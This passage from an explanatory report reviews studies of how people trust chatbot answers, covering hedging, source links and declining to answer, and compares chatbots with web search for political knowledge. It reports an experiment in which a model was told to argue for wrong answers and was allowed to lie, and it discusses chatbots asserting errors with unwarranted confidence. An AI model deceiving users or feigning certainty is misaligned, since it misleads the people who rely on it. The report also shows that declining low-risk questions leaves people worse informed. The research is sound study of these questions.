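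When readers saw the models' usual explanations, they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations mostly did not convey it to readers.

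Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers did about equally badly with the long explanations, which were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest, which were a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (54% and 57% on the same measure). This matters because chatbots tend to give long explanations whether or not their answers are right.

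Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Some of this was because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models answered only about half of the set correctly. People who expected the models to perform as usual would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions less easily explains why people failed to tell good answers from bad ones, although the models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old.

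Warren and colleagues found the same weakness in a much larger group. They showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the screenshot contained a serious error, such as a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. On average, people rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. Labelling an answer "high confidence" instead of "low confidence" raised its average rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about the same as the difference between wrong and right answers. However, participants couldn't look anything up and weren't choosing a dose for themselves.

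*I'm Not Sure, But…* gives a better measure of harm, because participants could check the answers and some had no chatbot. In the experiment, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group also saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong, all stated without hedging.

| Share of people's final answers that were right | With Copilot's plain answer | With no AI |
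|---|---|---|
| Questions Copilot got right | 88.5% | 77.9% |
| Questions Copilot got wrong | 33.0% | 64.7% |

A plainly stated wrong answer roughly halved people's accuracy. They were free to check it, but mostly didn't search for themselves. People given Copilot's answers reported doing their own internet search for about 19% of questions, compared with about 93% for people without AI.

Experience does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue for a set answer. In the third of four experiments, the last discussion was about the question each student had got right with the most confidence, and the model always argued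 for the wrong answer.

Some students learned the correct answer after every discussion. A model that had been right four times in a row persuaded 67% of them to switch to the wrong answer, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded only 21%. Among students who didn't get this feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded 38% and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. Without feedback, students apparently couldn't tell that a model had always been wrong.

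These rates overstate how often an ordinary, out-of-date chatbot would persuade people of a wrong answer, because the researchers told the model to be persuasive and allowed it to lie. Arguing for the wrong answer in a conversation persuaded 42% of students, compared with 17% for a message that only stated it. But the result on feedback probably applies more widely. For example, the Cardiff voter wrongly told to bring photo ID may never learn of the mistake.

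### Chatbots compared with ordinary searching

Search engines also return false and outdated pages, so these findings don't show that people would be better informed without chatbots. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with internet search. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, and one works at Anthropic, whose Claude was among the models studied. They estimate that up to 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for political information before the 2024 election, and 87% of those who did found them accurate.

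Their main trial randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an internet search engine. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Before and after doing the research, participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements on a seven-point scale. The topics they didn't research served as a comparison.

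In both groups, research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones. The changes were modest, around 0.1 to 0.2 points, and nearly the same for chatbots and search. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. In separate trials with another 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing views made no detectable difference. This conflicts less with the students' experience than it seems to, because Jones and colleagues measured belief in the exact answer the model was arguing for, while these trials measured belief in a range of statements about a topic.

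The trial found no clear difference between chatbots and search, so "as effectively" is a little too strong. In the researchers' statistical model, the benefit of doing research was 0.26, and chatbots did better than search by 0.02, with a 95% range of −0.09 to 0.13. Search could therefore be better by about a third of that benefit, or chatbots could be better by half of it. The researchers had decided in advance that differences within ±0.05 were too small to matter, and the range extends beyond that in both directions. The result is still good evidence against a large average harm.

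The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That seems fair for broad political knowledge. But the finding doesn't show whether chatbots mislead people about a benefit that changed in April or the rules for a Welsh election, because people's knowledge can improve on average while some answers do serious damage.

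If a chatbot were right on 90% of questions, and people responded to its right and wrong answers as they did to Copilot's in the medical experiment, they would be right 83% of the time, compared with 77% without AI. On the 10% of questions the chatbot got wrong, though, their accuracy would still fall from 65% to 33%. On these figures, a chatbot helps on average if it is right more than about 75% of the time.

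The errors may also affect mostly the same people. If a chatbot were right on 95% of questions from England but only 60% of those from Scotland, then by the same arithmetic English users would gain about eight percentage points and Scottish users would lose about six. A UK-wide trial would show an overall benefit because most participants would be English. These rates are invented, but Full Fact and Which? both found chatbots overlooking differences between parts of the UK.

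Luettgau and colleagues did not study the newest chatbots, which usually search the web. Search should make outdated answers rarer, so results today may be more favourable than in their trial. But many search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so people who avoid chatbots may still be reading machine-written answers.

### What the proposed remedies gain and cost

Chatbots could hedge doubtful answers, show their sources or decline to answer. Experiments have directly tested the first two. The closest evidence on declining comes from the group in the medical experiment that had no AI. The table shows the share of people's final answers that were correct. The rows are not comparable with each other because the experiments used different questions.

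| Change | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "I'm not sure, but…" to half the answers | 33% → 48% | 89% → 90% |
| Adding three source links to a one-sentence answer | 22% → 32% | 67% → 73% |
| Giving no answer, so that people look for themselves | 33% → 65% | 89% → 78% |

Hedging recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to Copilot's wrong answers. The researchers added hedges at random to both right and wrong answers, so a hedge didn't indicate which answers to doubt. Hedging seems to have made people more careful in general, since they also did better on wrong answers without a hedge (44% right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw one). The effect might fade in a product that hedged every answer, as people learned to skip the hedges.

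But people were less willing to use the system, with an average score of 2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25. An impersonal version ("It's unclear, but…") did not reduce willingness, but it helped less, raising people's accuracy to 40% when the system's answer was wrong.

Hedges should be more useful when they match the model's actual uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by counting only the cases where the wording fit the model's internal probability. Readers became better at judging which answers were right, but their final answers were no more accurate. People can learn from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but not what the right answer is, and these readers lacked the specialist knowledge to find it. How much a good hedge helps therefore depends on whether the user can look up the answer, which is usually easy for a benefit rate or a polling rule.

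Numerical confidence labels look less promising. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the labels had very small effects on people's impressions, and ratings often didn't differ from those of answers with no label. Their interviews with eight users suggest this is partly because people interpret the labels differently. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, a belief that makes users less likely to check it themselves.

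In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, **showing sources** made participants more accurate both when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Links to sources cut agreement with its wrong one-sentence answers from 78% to 68%. They also added about 30 seconds per question. Adding an explanation instead of links raised agreement with wrong answers to 83%. With both an explanation and links, which many chatbots now provide, agreement was 77%, almost the same as with neither.

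The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong without help, so the wrong answers were unusually believable. The links also led to real pages that were mostly accurate, and a reader who clicked could often find the mistake. Links help less when the page is out of date, as Stirling Council's was.

Visible contradictions also make people warier. When the assistant's explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, 70% of participants agreed with the answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was coherent. Warning users that a chatbot gave conflicting answers to the same question might have a similar effect.

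**Declining to answer** has the largest potential benefit and the clearest drawback. In the medical experiment, people without AI did about 32 points better on the questions Copilot got wrong and about 11 points worse on those it got right. Withholding an answer would therefore help on average only if the answer had more than about a one in four chance of being wrong. A chatbot that often declined when the risk was lower would leave people worse informed.

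Even this estimate overstates how well users do when a chatbot declines to answer. The questions were yes-or-no, so a person who knew nothing would be right half the time by guessing. Nearly all the paid participants searched for an answer, but at home some people would give up. In a Reuters Institute survey on using chatbots for news, 35% of respondents valued the sense that they could get an answer to any question, so admitting limits seems to carry a real commercial risk.

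Companies would have a stronger reason to accept that risk if wrong answers did them more harm. Warren and colleagues found that people's trust fell sharply, but only after the researchers revealed that an answer was wrong. A "high confidence" label made the disappointment worse. If users never discover the mistake, the company loses nothing when its chatbot sounds sure.
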